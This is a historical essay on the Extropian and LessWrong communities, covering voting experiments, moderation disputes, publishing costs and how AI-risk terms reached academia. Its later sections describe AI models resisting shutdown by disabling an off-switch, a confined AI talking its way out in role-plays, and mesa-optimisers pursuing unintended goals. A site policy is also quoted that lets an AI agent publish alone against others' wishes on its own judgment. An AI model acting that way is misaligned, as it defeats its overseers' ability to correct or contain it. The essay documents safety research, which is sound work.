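Karma was the only formal requirement for publishing, but regular users expected newcomers to know the Sequences. These were Yudkowsky's essays, mostly from Overcoming Bias, which he had arranged in reading order. RationalWiki's article *LessWrong*, which is hostile to the site, complains that they are longer than *The Lord of the Rings* and that members treated them as essential. A newcomer who raised an objection that Yudkowsky had already answered could expect a link to the relevant essay.

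Essays are easier to link to than a single long treatise. The administrators made linking easier still on 12 March 2009 by opening a wiki, a set of pages that users edit together. A term could have its own page, with a short definition and links to the posts that had introduced or discussed it. Someone who wanted to warn of an "affective death spiral", in which praise for something leads to ever greater praise, could use the phrase and link to its page. Readers who didn't know the term could follow the link and return to the argument a few minutes later.

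SL4's subscribers had relied mainly on Yudkowsky's glossary, but on the LessWrong wiki any user could improve a definition or add a better link.

The wiki made it easy to keep using homemade terms. RationalWiki points out that LessWrong had its own name, "requiredism", for what philosophers call compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if earlier causes determine their actions. The "fallacy of gray" was close to what others call the continuum fallacy. Editors could mention the standard name on a term's page, but a writer who could link to a definition had less need to check whether the idea already had a name outside the site.

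### What one early vote can do

If readers vote partly according to the score they see, karma measures luck as well as quality. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested this on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. For five months, they randomly gave some new comments a false upvote and others a false downvote, and left the rest as a control group. Because the assignment was random, any later difference in scores must have come from the false votes rather than the comments' quality.

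The study covered 101,281 comments. The first person to see a comment was 32 per cent more likely to upvote it if it had been given a false upvote. The advantage grew, and these comments finished with scores 25 per cent higher on average. They were also 30 per cent more likely to reach a very high score, according to MIT News. False downvotes had no such lasting effect. Some readers copied the downvote while others corrected it, and the two reactions cancelled out (Taylor 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*).

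At least part of the effect of a false upvote came from people changing their opinion of the comment. The researchers could follow the same users over time, and Taylor reports little evidence that false upvotes attracted different kinds of voters, such as more generous ones.

The effect was small in absolute terms. Gizmodo reports that later readers rated the comments 308,515 times, or about three times each, so a gain of 25 per cent was less than one point for an average comment. The effect appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, information technology, general news or "fun". AI risk is hard to match to any of these subjects because people discuss it both as a technical problem and as a cause.

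In *META*, a post about the experiment, a LessWrong user noted that the news site did not sort its comments by popularity, and suggested that the bias would be worse on a site that did, like LessWrong. An early upvote there would bring a comment more readers as well as approval.

A second experiment is more relevant because it ran on Reddit, which also sorts by score and whose code LessWrong had borrowed. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, used a program that picked a new post every two minutes and voted it up, voted it down or left it alone. A separate program did the same for comments. The programs voted after a delay of up to an hour and recorded the score four days later. The experiments covered about 93,000 posts and 96,000 comments.

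| False vote | News site, comments | Reddit, posts | Reddit, comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 25% higher | 11% higher | No significant gain in the average |
| Down | No lasting effect | 5% lower | 37% lower |

For comments, Glenski and Weninger found nearly the opposite of what Muchnik and his colleagues had found. Sorting may explain some of the difference. Reddit normally displays only the top 200 comments on a post, so an early downvote can put a comment where few people will see it and correct its score. On LessWrong, three downvotes could hide a comment, but one could not.

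Both experiments support the claim that early votes influence later ones, but neither shows how large the effect was on LessWrong, or whether upvotes or downvotes mattered more there. LessWrong's users also knew each other better. Glenski and Weninger found that over 99.9 per cent of Reddit comments were replies to someone the writer had never answered before. On the news site, herding varied with whether voters regarded the comment's author as a friend or an enemy. An author's name probably counted for more on LessWrong, where regulars argued with each other for years. The site had an optional setting that hid names and scores, but only readers who already cared about the problem were likely to turn it on.

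### An experiment on LessWrong itself

In February 2012 a LessWrong user noticed that many of the highest-scoring posts had a first comment that began with "Upvoted". This was weak evidence that the comments raised the scores, since a good post would attract both votes and praise. *LW anchoring experiment* describes how the writer Gwern tested whether the first comment had an effect. He and a few other authors tossed a coin whenever they published something, then used a second account to post vague praise ("very interesting") on heads or equally vague criticism ("not very interesting") on tails. The account did not vote. Gwern recorded each post's score a month later.

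The experiment produced only 17 results. The eight posts that received praise averaged 44 points, against about 21 for the nine that received criticism. But one of the praised posts scored 120, and without it their average falls to 33. A test that uses only the order of the scores gave a probability of about 11 per cent of seeing so large a difference by chance, or 20 per cent without that post. Gwern thought there was probably some effect but did not consider ten points important. He also had no posts without a planted comment for comparison, so the difference could have come from the praise, the criticism or both.

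Gwern's clearer result was that the planted comments offering empty praise ended up close to zero on average, while those offering empty criticism fell to about −6, well below the level at which a comment collapsed. The praise and criticism were almost mirror images, so the quality of the reasoning can hardly explain the gap. Gwern concluded that LessWrong was hostile to badly argued criticism but not to "fluffy praise". This is a double standard, but it doesn't show that users punished disagreement with the site's main beliefs, since most people would be more annoyed to read "not enough math" under somebody's essay than "just enough math".

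*The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (Na and DeDeo, 2022), a much larger study, examined how users argued in 25,841 LessWrong posts and 708,807 replies. Na and DeDeo sorted comments by their characteristic words and phrases, using categories they had derived from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Challenges to a point's relevance or to someone's assumptions made up 7.4 per cent of the arguments on LessWrong and 14.4 per cent on the Reddit forum. LessWrong users talked more about proof and probability, but personal experience was the most common kind of argument on both sites.

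On the Reddit forum, challenges to relevance were 42 per cent less likely to change someone's mind than arguments about causes and examples. Na and DeDeo found similar but weaker patterns in votes. A critic who says a whole discussion rests on an irrelevant question may therefore score badly partly because of the form of the criticism. The categories don't record whether a comment agreed with the majority, so they can't show how much of a critic's low score was due to the opinion itself.

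Years later, LessWrong users voted again on a set of older posts in an annual review. The correlation between a post's karma and its review score was 0.36, or 0.43 without one outlier. First impressions and later judgements agreed to some extent, but this is not independent evidence that karma was reliable, because people were more likely to have read posts with high karma.

### The deletion of Roko's post

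LessWrong's best-known act of moderation did not involve voting. It concerned "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", which a user called Roko published on 23 July 2010, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. Roko suggested that a future friendly AI might punish people who had understood how important it was to create such an AI but had not given everything they could to the project. The AI would want to have existed sooner because about 150,000 people die every day. Roko also wondered whether it would be more likely to punish people who had thought about this possibility, in which case merely reading his post could be dangerous.

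The idea, later called "Roko's basilisk", drew on Yudkowsky's view that a person whom someone else can accurately predict should choose as though the choice also determined the prediction. On this view, an AI known to punish slackers might get more donations from people who foresaw the punishment, so the future would seem to influence the past. Rolf Nelson had made a similar proposal on SL4, except that people were to deter an AI.

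The argument has an obvious weakness. Once the AI exists, punishing people cannot make it arrive earlier, and it gains nothing from threatening people who would ignore the threat. Yudkowsky later said the basilisk would not work as Roko had described. At the time, he replied with insults and wrote that such posts gave superintelligences more reason to attempt blackmail. He also said users had told him of nightmares. Four hours later, according to RationalWiki, he deleted the post and all its comments. He then tried to prevent any discussion of the subject on the site.

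Roko was one of the site's top contributors, but his karma did not protect his post from deletion. The rules in *About Less Wrong* cover deleting spam, off-topic posts and comments by people who ignored heavy downvoting, but not ideas that a moderator considers dangerous to read. Yudkowsky alone judged that the post was dangerous. One defence of his decision is that votes are a poor way to handle such a danger, since users have to read a post before voting on it. But that defence depends on the danger being real, and nobody could check whether it was once he had removed the argument along with the replies that might have refuted it.

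The deletion also failed to suppress the idea. It made the idea famous, and journalists still mention it when they write about the site. Roko left and deleted thousands of his own posts and comments, which leaves a gap in the record of those years. When he briefly returned, he agreed that his post should not be public and wished he had never learned of such ideas, so it is hard for critics of the deletion to present him as a dissenter whom Yudkowsky silenced.

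Roko accepted more of LessWrong's main beliefs than most readers did and drew a frightening conclusion from them. Because he wasn't criticising those beliefs, the case provides little evidence of how the site treated criticism.

### GiveWell's critique and the charge of conformity

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of SIAI on LessWrong and advised people not to donate to it. According to RationalWiki's summary, he found the institute's case for its own work poorly argued and thought it relied on small probabilities of huge consequences. He also complained that its staff did not engage with mainstream AI research, avoided testing their claims and had little basis for thinking themselves unusually rational.

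This post attacked the organisation that Yudkowsky had helped found, on the site he had started. Readers still voted it up until it became the most popular post in LessWrong's history, which suggests that karma did not simply reward agreement.

Some users doubted that this showed tolerance. One argued in the comments on the critique that less prominent people had made similar criticisms in the site's discussion area and hardly anyone had noticed. Karnofsky, by contrast, ran a respected organisation that advised donors, and he wrote at length and politely. Another user thought that when people on the site asked for more dissent, they meant exceptionally clever dissent, while they accepted much less clever comments that agreed with them. Others replied that those who complained of downvotes for unpopular opinions had usually been rude or argued badly. They mentioned users who had criticised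 some of the site's favourite ideas, including a fast intelligence explosion, and still gained karma.

These positions are easier to reconcile than the users seem to have thought. The success of Karnofsky's post shows that LessWrong did not bury all criticism. Critics may still have faced a higher standard, since his post would have met almost any standard. Gwern's planted comments give some support to this milder charge, because readers punished empty criticism but tolerated empty praise. However, even RationalWiki concedes that it was not uncommon for LessWrong members to change their minds when they met a good argument.

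Testing whether voters penalized criticism would require comparing critical and friendly posts of similar quality by writers of similar standing, and nobody appears to have done this. Without that comparison, a critic's low score could reflect conformity, a weak argument or an unfamiliar name. Karnofsky's criticism began a long exchange, and he later withdrew much of what he had argued.

### The rebuilt site

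LessWrong's voting rules did not stop its best writers from leaving. Around 2013, Yudkowsky turned to fan fiction and the popular contributor Scott Alexander started his own blog, according to a history of LessWrong on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do good as effectively as possible. The karma system had been much the same in the site's busiest years, so it cannot by itself explain either the site's growth or its later decline.

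A full-time team relaunched LessWrong on new software in late 2017, and the original version closed in March 2018. On the new site, votes from users with more karma count for more. Every vote counted at the user's full strength until June 2018, when users became able to choose between a normal vote and a strong one.

If an established user's strong vote is worth six points and a newcomer's normal vote is worth one, two established users can cancel the votes of twelve newcomers. Weighting votes this way protects the site from crowds of strangers who arrive to vote for one side of a quarrel, and gives more influence to people whose past writing others found useful. But those people gained their karma by pleasing earlier voters, so they may pass on those voters' tastes along with their standards. The original site gave every upvote the same weight, regardless of the voter's karma.

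The LessWrong team separated votes on a comment's quality from votes on whether readers agree with it. A reader can now upvote a comment as a useful contribution and also mark it as wrong. This directly addresses the complaint about conformity, because an unpopular opinion no longer needs to lose karma. It works only if people keep the two judgements apart, and someone who strongly disagrees with a comment will often think it badly argued too. Even so, the disagreement is now visible, and a critic with a high quality score and a low agreement score has some evidence that people were listening.

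The team also runs the Alignment Forum, where the discussion is more technical and only approved members can publish directly. Like Yudkowsky's screened list of 1999, it restricts who may write, but outsiders can read everything and, once registered, comment on LessWrong, where the posts also appear.

Moderators also shape discussion on the new LessWrong by deciding which posts belong on the front page and which stay on an author's personal blog. LessWrong's *Site Meta*, an index of announcements, lists a May 2019 guide to this distinction and a September 2021 announcement of a service that gives authors feedback and proofreading on their drafts. Academic journals do similar work before publication, but LessWrong authors can publish without it.

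### Rules on AI-written text

Voting depends on people reading posts, and language models can produce posts much faster than anyone can read them. By March 2025 LessWrong had adopted a policy on writing from these models. First-time writers could not submit any model-generated text. Established users could use a model as an assistant if they added significant value, checked every claim and avoided a typical chatbot style. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute on every 50 words. They could also include unedited output in a labelled, collapsed section.

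In 2026 LessWrong replaced most of this with a stricter rule for posts. Authors must put AI output in a marked block that names the model. This includes model-written text that a person revised and a person's text that a model substantially rewrote. Light editing is exempt, as is research help if the author does not borrow the model's wording. A detection program rejects posts that score above a threshold, including those by established users.

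The team explained the rule by arguing that writing serves as testimony. When people write that something surprised them or that they are confident of a claim, readers learn about the writer's mind as well as the subject, and can ask for the reasons. If a model wrote the sentence, the supposed author may have no reasons to give. The argument suits a community that wants to correct its members' thinking, and it explains why the team did not want to judge text on quality alone.

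One moderator worried more than the others that AI text would damage the site's culture, and wanted the blocks to look more like quotations. Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, objected that the rule would force him to label several of his widely read posts as AI output, because he often dictates a draft, has a model tidy it up and then edits the result. The moderators answered that those posts were fine and had scored zero on their detector. They allowed for dictation if the later editing was light, but admitted that for substantial editing they would "know it when we see it".

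A section of the 2025 policy still applies to AI agents, programs that can act on a website without a person directing each step. An agent normally needs a human co-author who puts real effort into a post and vouches for it. However, an agent may post alone if it has information few people know and has carefully concluded that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future. This holds even if somebody would prefer to keep the information secret.

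## What the networks cost and who supported them

Max More's magazine, *Extropy*, began as 50 photocopies that he and a partner gave to anyone who would take one. More told the Extropians list in June 2001 that the Extropy Institute had started with "practically zero money". The networks still cost money, and their tools were cheap partly because other people paid for them. By about 2006 the leading writers also had an institutional base, a term that here covers paid posts, grants, journals, degree programmes and host organisations.

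### A newsletter and a mailing list

Suppose a group in 1995 mails its members a newsletter of twelve half-size pages four times a year. (The Extropy Institute's newsletter, *Exponent*, was quarterly.) Each copy takes three sheets, printed on both sides and folded in half, which makes six photocopied sides. Copy shops charged as little as 2 or 3 cents a side for large orders, and at 3 cents the copying costs 18 cents. *How to Make a Zine* (Owens, 1995), a guide to producing amateur magazines, gives the postage for a newsletter of this size as 32 cents, so each copy costs 50 cents to copy and mail.

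A group sending more than 200 copies at a time could pay $85 a year for a bulk permit, sort the copies itself and post them for 22.6 cents each. For 500 readers, the annual bill would be 500 × 4 × 40.6 cents plus the permit, or $897. The year chosen makes little difference, since a one-ounce letter cost 29 cents to post in 1991 and 33 cents in 1999, according to USPS's *Rates for Domestic Letters Since 1863* (2013).

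*Costs*, a hobby group's budget from 1997, lists prices for running a mailing list. The group expected to pay $560 for a web address, a year's hosting and a set-up fee, plus $5 for every 50,000 messages. It budgeted $30 a month for traffic, enough for 300,000 messages. No hobby group writes that much, so the host must have counted each subscriber's copy as a separate message, at a hundredth of a cent per copy.

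The table applies these prices to a list with 45 messages a day, the average in the Extropians archive that Kane made searchable. The last column assumes the host sends each subscriber one daily digest containing all the messages. The figures for the list exclude the $560.

| Readers | Newsletter, per year | List, messages sent singly | List, daily digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $100 | $82 | $2 |
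| 500 | $897 | $821 | $18 |
| 2,000 | $3,333 | $3,285 | $73 |

The newsletter's bill for 2,000 readers is probably a little high, because offset printing is cheaper than photocopying for long runs. *Roll Your Own*, another guide, recommends photocopying only for fewer than 200 copies, while Owens says offset becomes cheaper at 500. Copying at 2 cents a side would save $480.

At these prices, an extra reader on a busy list cost about $1.64 a year, almost exactly as much as an extra reader of a posted newsletter. In September 1993 Cromwell, who wrote the Extropians' software, put the cost higher, at $5 to $10 a year for each user. The list ran on a commercial computer whose owner charged for processing, disk space and mail, and these charges were the institute's main expense in running it. Digests lowered costs much only where the host charged by the message, since a host that charged by the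 amount of text would have had little reason to give a discount.

Email was cheap for the amount of text each reader received. In the statistics that Wilson forwarded in 1994, the average message was 2,548 characters long, about as much as fits on a half-size page. Subscribers to a list with 45 messages a day would therefore receive almost as much text in a day as the newsletter's 48 pages provided in a year. Mailing a year of those messages in 36-page issues would have cost about $350 per reader even at the bulk rate, over two hundred times as much as email.

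Editors spent time as well as money. Gunderloy (1988), in *How to Publish a Fanzine*, reported that his review magazine lost about $800 in 1985, roughly broke even in 1986 on twice the circulation and lost another $800 or so in the first half of 1987. He also missed term-paper deadlines because of it. *Extropy* eventually had a print run of about 4,000, but More (2001), in *Extropy magazine*, called producing it "a tremendous amount of work", and he could not afford to pay writers. A subscriber who ran several mailing lists claimed that they took almost no effort after the initial set-up. More agreed that running the list was not a big effort, but said that the institute's other lists, the archive and the web pages together took significant work.

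### What it cost to read

A message of 2,548 characters is roughly 425 words, so reading 45 such messages at 250 words a minute takes about 76 minutes. This is an upper estimate, since some of the text would be headers and quoted earlier messages, but few people with a job could have spent even half as long every day.

Email also shifted the burden of long or pointless contributions from editors to readers. Adding a page to a newsletter with 500 readers cost the editor another $7.50 in copying, which was a reason to cut. Sending a message to 500 subscribers cost nothing extra, but if they all read it, they spent about 14 hours on it between them. Each subscriber had to sort through messages after they arrived, work that a print editor had done for everyone in advance.

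Cromwell suggested charging subscribers a yearly fee of $5 to $10 and giving them an account of electronic money to spend on sending mail and on the software's special features. He described the scheme as only an idea "on the table". Charging for mail would have discouraged idle messages, but it might also have discouraged newcomers, who could not yet know whether anyone wanted to hear from them.

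Subscribers saved time by skipping most messages. Someone who spent five seconds on each subject line and then read five messages needed about 12 minutes a day instead of 76. Cromwell's filters automated some of this sorting. The archive's monthly folders, such as *Extropians* for August 2000, also let visitors sort messages by author, date or thread. They could follow one argument years later without reading the rest of that month's messages. On LessWrong, linking to Yudkowsky's essays saved regulars from repeating themselves but left newcomers with a very long reading list.

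In late 1997 one Extropian complained that he had given the list a year and it was not working because there was too much noise. Others thought the complainers should do more themselves. Michael Lorrey (1997) suggested they write privately to ignorant newcomers and explain their mistakes in detail. He found it odd that ardent libertarians were so "welfarish" about noise, expecting someone else to deal with it.

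Lee Daniel Crocker (1997) recognized that the scarce resource was the time and attention of a few people, whom subscribers would follow to any list. He already managed four lists and had spare server space, so he could create another "tonight for nothing", but he expected nobody to care. He proposed that the institute pay someone to condense the political and economic discussion for the economist David Friedman, who was too busy to read it all, and relay his replies. Crocker was willing to pay a higher subscription for that.

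### The trouble with charging

The institute had already tried charging for the list. Eric Watt Forste (1996) recalled that administering the fee had more than used up the income. Subscribers who paid even a small sum expected much better service from a mostly volunteer staff, and several valuable contributors left.

But the institute needed money. Its yearly dues had fallen from $45 to $30, and More doubted that it could survive much longer on dues that low. In November 1997 he set new rates of $95 for ordinary members in the United States, $60 for members abroad and $30 for students (More, 1997, *Extropy Institute*). Benefactors could pay $500 a year for three years, or $750 for one. He also planned to let only members post to the list, though anyone could still read it. When subscribers doubted that the institute was worth the money, More answered that it would not exist without its members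 (More, 1997, *Member benefits, list changes, ExI*).

Hanson (1997), in *New option*, objected that $95 was far too much, and compared the institute's plan to the regulation of American railways. Regulators had made the railways subsidise passenger trains with profits from freight. When lorries began to take the freight, the regulators would not let the railways cut their prices, and the railways went out of business. The institute was likewise hoping to pay for its other work by taxing the list, but Hanson argued that the tax could not be very high because anyone could start a competing list.

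In May 1998, More announced a compromise. The existing list would stay open to everyone, and members would get a second list for discussing ideas in more depth.

Hanson's argument seems right, but it is awkward for the institute, because the easier it was to start a mailing list, the less anyone could earn by running one. Before the web became common, people with Extropian interests had found each other mainly through the magazine, which gave them a reason to support the institute. Cheap tools helped the network grow but removed that reason. Paid membership peaked while the institute was still printing the magazine and had not recovered by 2001, although far more people had heard of the ideas by then.

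### Universities, employers and volunteers

Universities and employers paid for some of the equipment, probably without thinking of it as a contribution. In *PARTY*, Whitaker (1994) invited Extropians to his house the night before their first conference. He sent the invitation from his account at Silicon Graphics, the computer company where he worked, to several addresses, including a Bay Area Extropian list on a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

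The 1994 statistics give the addresses of thirteen people who wrote to the main list that week. The four who used university accounts wrote at least 30 per cent of the text. One of the four was More, the institute's president. According to Freyermuth's *The Future Hasn't Started Yet*, he was still a doctoral student at the University of Southern California when a journalist met him in 1995. One quiet week is too small a sample to show how much of the list's traffic usually came from universities.

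Universities paid Price's scientists to work on the subjects they discussed with distant colleagues, whereas most Extropians earned their living from something else. When Hanson objected to the $95 fee, he was a health policy scholar at Berkeley. By 2001 More was working for a business strategy company. The institute had once employed him full-time, but at what he called "a pitiful salary". A day job let people write without asking anyone to fund the subject, but only in their spare time or when they could get away with it at work.

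Volunteers did much of the rest. Cromwell took time from his engineering degree to write the software, and David McFadzean ran the lists in the late 1990s. At $10 an hour, an hour of such work a day would have been worth $3,650 a year, more than the cost of delivering 45 messages a day to 2,000 people. Unpaid help was also unreliable. The rules the institute adopted in August 1998 included a complaints procedure, but its notice, *META*, warned that an organisation "staffed by voluntary labor" could not guarantee to follow it.

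### When the community had an institutional base

The Extropy Institute provided a limited institutional base. It was a tax-exempt corporation with a magazine, conferences and, for a time, a paid president, but it supported transhumanism in general, and AI risk was only a small part of that. Moravec and Minsky had university posts in AI, but their job was to build intelligent machines, and nobody paid them to work out how such machines might go wrong.

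| Period | Main support | Was there "no institutional base" for work on AI risk? |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–1999 | Extropy Institute, volunteers, day jobs, university and company accounts | Nearly true |
| 2000–2004 | The same, with SIAI from 2000 | Partly true |
| 2005–2012 | SIAI, FHI and Hanson's tenured post | False for the leading writers, true for most participants |
| From 2017 | A full-time team at LessWrong | False for the site itself |

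SIAI made Yudkowsky a research fellow, and by June 2001 it could afford to sponsor an Extropian conference. Money had clearly been short two years earlier, when he hoped to recruit millionaires to his Singularitarians list. One small institute was a narrow base of support, but unlike the Extropy Institute, SIAI existed to work on advanced AI.

FHI made a larger difference when it opened in 2005, because it gave Bostrom a position at Oxford and could lend the university's name to other people's writing. It sponsored Overcoming Bias from November 2006 and LessWrong from 2009. The sponsorship brought unpaid bloggers like Finney and McCluskey readers and respectability, but no income. SIAI's clearest contribution to LessWrong was the position Yudkowsky held at SIAI while he founded the site and wrote for it. Most other contributors still wrote in their own time.

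Large donations came after the first mailing lists. In the Roots of Progress newsletter, More contrasts the two penniless graduate students who started the Extropy Institute with the "millions" that Silicon Valley later gave to organisations that grew out of the movement, but he doesn't name the donors or the organisations. By May 2012, SIAI's appeal to donors mattered enough that Karnofsky, a charity evaluator, published a long argument against giving to it.

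The Extropy Institute closed before that argument was made. Some time after 2004, its board voted unanimously to close it on the grounds that its mission was "essentially completed", according to the institute's *Support our future*.

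## How terms moved from lists and blogs into academic papers

Nick Bostrom's six-page conference paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) appeared two years before FHI opened, when he was already at Oxford's philosophy faculty. Two of its ten references are to web pages by Yudkowsky, one a treatise on Friendly AI and the other an account of role-plays in which someone playing a confined AI tried to talk its way out. Bostrom called the role-plays "preliminary experimental evidence" that a real superintelligence could do the same. Another reference is to a discussion of Vernor Vinge's singularity by Hanson and others in *Extropy Online*. People who read the proceedings could pick up ideas from the mailing lists without having heard of them.

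A term becomes easier to cite in stages:

1. Someone uses it in a thread, where the other participants can work out its meaning from the argument.
2. Someone defines it on a web page with a stable address, so that people can link to it.
3. An institute issues a technical report, whose title, authors and date fit in a reference list.
4. A writer with academic standing uses it in a refereed paper.
5. Authors with no connection to the network use it.

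Few terms went through all these stages in order, and some skipped most of them.

### Existential risk

The phrase "existential risk" may have entered academic writing without first circulating on a mailing list. Its earliest firmly dated use is in Bostrom's 2002 article "Existential Risks", published in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. He defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The journal was peer-reviewed, but transhumanists ran it and it had begun as the *Journal of Transhumanism*, so its referees' approval was weak evidence of what other philosophers would think.

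The definition covers some disasters that kill nobody. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence creating a "false utopia" that people might now think desirable but that had irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. Later writers often use the term more narrowly. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) treats extinction as the distinctive concern of AI safety and leaves out lost potential.

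In 2003 Bostrom also used the concept to argue for building superintelligence sooner. He considered advanced nanotechnology another existential risk. If people built a superintelligence first, it could protect them from nanotechnology, but if nanotechnology came first, they would have to survive both. He concluded that the best course seemed to be building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

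The phrase had spread well beyond transhumanism by 2012, when Cambridge academics used it in the name of a new research centre.

### Friendly AI

The term "Friendly AI" followed the stages more closely. Yudkowsky circulated a draft of *Creating Friendly AI* in April 2001, and the finished treatise gave people a long document to cite. It capitalized "Friendly" to mark a technical sense, a benevolent AI with particular design features that the treatise set out to describe.

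Bostrom used the term in an academic paper two years later but omitted most of the design. He wrote that a superintelligence's "top goal should be friendliness", with a small *f*, and also called such values philanthropic. Yudkowsky had wanted the machine to treat its programmers' description of its goal as evidence of what they meant. Bostrom similarly suggested that people could ask a superintelligence to work out the intention behind a request, but he put this in a different part of the paper and did not make it part of what "friendly" meant. His reference list also dated the treatise 2003, which made the idea seem two years newer than it was.

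Yudkowsky himself later published in academic books. In 2006 he circulated a draft chapter on SL4, which provoked the argument with Bill Hibbard about smiling faces. The chapter came out in 2008 in an Oxford University Press volume that Bostrom co-edited, so subscribers could criticise the draft two years before most academics could read the chapter. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote for a Cambridge handbook, discussed both how to make increasingly intelligent machines safe and whether machines could have moral status. Yudkowsky had no degree, and Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, helped him publish both chapters.

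### The paperclip maximiser

In the earliest known use, Yudkowsky mentioned a "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips" in a message to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003. That summer, Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden, held from 28 July to 2 August. He used making as many paperclips as possible to illustrate a completely arbitrary goal that a superintelligence might have. Later in the paper, well-meaning programmers make a mistake, and their machine turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

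Yudkowsky's message came about five months before the conference, but authors submit conference papers well in advance, so Bostrom may have written his example first. Yudkowsky thinks he used the example in an even earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but nobody seems to have claimed the money. The two men had been arguing since 1998, and either could have got the paperclip example from the other in an unrecorded conversation.

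LessWrong's wiki gave the paperclip maximizer a stable definition, but its account of the idea's origin changed. An old version of the wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* page credits Bostrom with the first description. Editors later credited conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom in about 2003, and then a mention by Yudkowsky on the Extropians list. Yudkowsky gives a more exact definition in *Paperclip maximizer*, a page on the Alignment Forum. The machine multiplies the number of paperclips by the seconds each one lasts, and chooses the action it expects to produce the highest total. It would prefer five paperclips that last 300 seconds (a total of 1,500) to ten that last 100 seconds (a total of 1,000).

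LessWrong's editors also changed the story's lesson. They renamed the machine a "squiggle maximizer" and explained that the story was originally about people who try to give a machine a sensible goal, but it ends up with a different one that seems completely arbitrary to them, such as making tiny molecular squiggles. Most readers had taken the story to be about people who give a machine the wrong goal, as in Bostrom's version with the careless programmers. One edit stated the original intention as a fact, and a later edit attributed it to Yudkowsky, who "has since stated" it.

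The later wording is better, because neither lesson is clear in the March 2003 message. In the same thread, Yudkowsky compared his paperclip maker to a mathematical model of an ideal learner, which he considered extremely effective, hostile and not conscious. In 2018, he explained what he had meant.

Outside the network, Bostrom usually gets the credit for the paperclip example. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* traces the idea to his 2003 paper, and Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call it "Bostrom's paperclip problem". Critics also object to the example. Andrus and colleagues want AI safety to move beyond "narrowly-framed thought experiments about paperclip-maximizing robots" and to compare the ways AI might affect society.

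### Corrigibility

The idea of corrigibility is much older than the word. In 1998, Bostrom proposed on the Extropians list that people should be able to overrule a superintelligence by vote. The word appeared in a 2014 technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly SIAI) by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and FHI's Stuart Armstrong. Robert Miles, who later became known for his videos about AI safety, had suggested it. The report became a workshop paper at a major AI conference in January 2015.

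In the paper, an AI is corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", such as switching it off or changing its goals. Building such an AI is difficult because almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist.

Suppose a robot scores 100 points for finishing its work and 0 for being shut down, and there is a one in five chance that its operators will press the shutdown button. Leaving the button alone gives it an expected 80 points and disabling the button gives it 100, so it disables the button. Its designers might try making shutdown worth 150 points, but then the robot would have a reason to get the button pressed and might misbehave until someone pressed it. Armstrong proposed adjusting the score so that shutdown was always worth exactly as much as carrying on. The robot would then have no reason to block the button or to press it. But it would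 also have no reason to repair a broken button, or to make sure that any machines it built would obey one. Soares and his co-authors left the problem open.

Other researchers took up the problem more readily than the term "corrigibility". In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind wrote about "safely interruptible" agents, and a group at Berkeley that included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote about an "off-switch game". The term's meaning also broadened online. The researcher Paul Christiano used it on his blog for a general disposition to keep people informed and in control, which includes much more than allowing a shutdown.

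### Mesa-optimisation

In mid-2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors introduced "mesa-optimisation" in a series of posts on the Alignment Forum and, within days, in a preprint. They formed the word from a Greek prefix that they took as the opposite of "meta". Mesa-optimisation happens when a training process searches for a good system and finds one that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. Their main analogy was evolution, which selected people for how many descendants they left but produced people who use contraception. Yudkowsky had earlier called such systems "optimization daemons".

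The same work introduced the term "inner alignment" for the problem of making the system's own goal match the one it was trained for. The wiki's note about squiggles therefore uses a 2019 term to explain a story from 2003.

The first peer-reviewed use of "mesa-optimisation" is hard to identify, partly because reviewers saw related work under another name. At a leading machine learning conference in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported training a program to play a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. They called this "goal misgeneralisation", which is easier to test for than "mesa-optimisation" because the term describes only the program's behaviour and does not require anyone to show that the program contains an internal search.

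Even writers within the network have used Hubinger's term somewhat cautiously. The LessWrong post *Unintentional AI safety research* uses "mesa-optimization" without defining it, but says it is unclear whether the phenomenon is worth worrying about.

The table compares the five terms.

| Term | Earliest firm date found | First academic publication or preprint | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 2002 | 2002, journal article | Bostrom |
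| Friendly AI | April 2001 | 2003, conference paper | Bostrom |
| Paperclip maximiser | March 2003 | 2003, conference paper | Bostrom |
| Corrigibility | 2014 | 2015, workshop paper | Members of MIRI and FHI |
| Mesa-optimisation | 2019 | 2019, preprint | Hubinger and others at or near MIRI |

Each of these terms entered the academic literature because members of the network or its institutes published it, not because an unconnected academic found it in a thread. The institutional base was therefore important, since a term had a much better chance of reaching the literature if one of its users could publish as an academic.

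### Orthogonality and "supergoal"

The term "orthogonality thesis" moved in the opposite direction, from an academic paper to LessWrong's wiki. Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, named the thesis and defined it as the claim that, with some caveats, a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. He had made nearly the same point to Yudkowsky on the Extropians list in December 1998, more than thirteen years before the paper named it.

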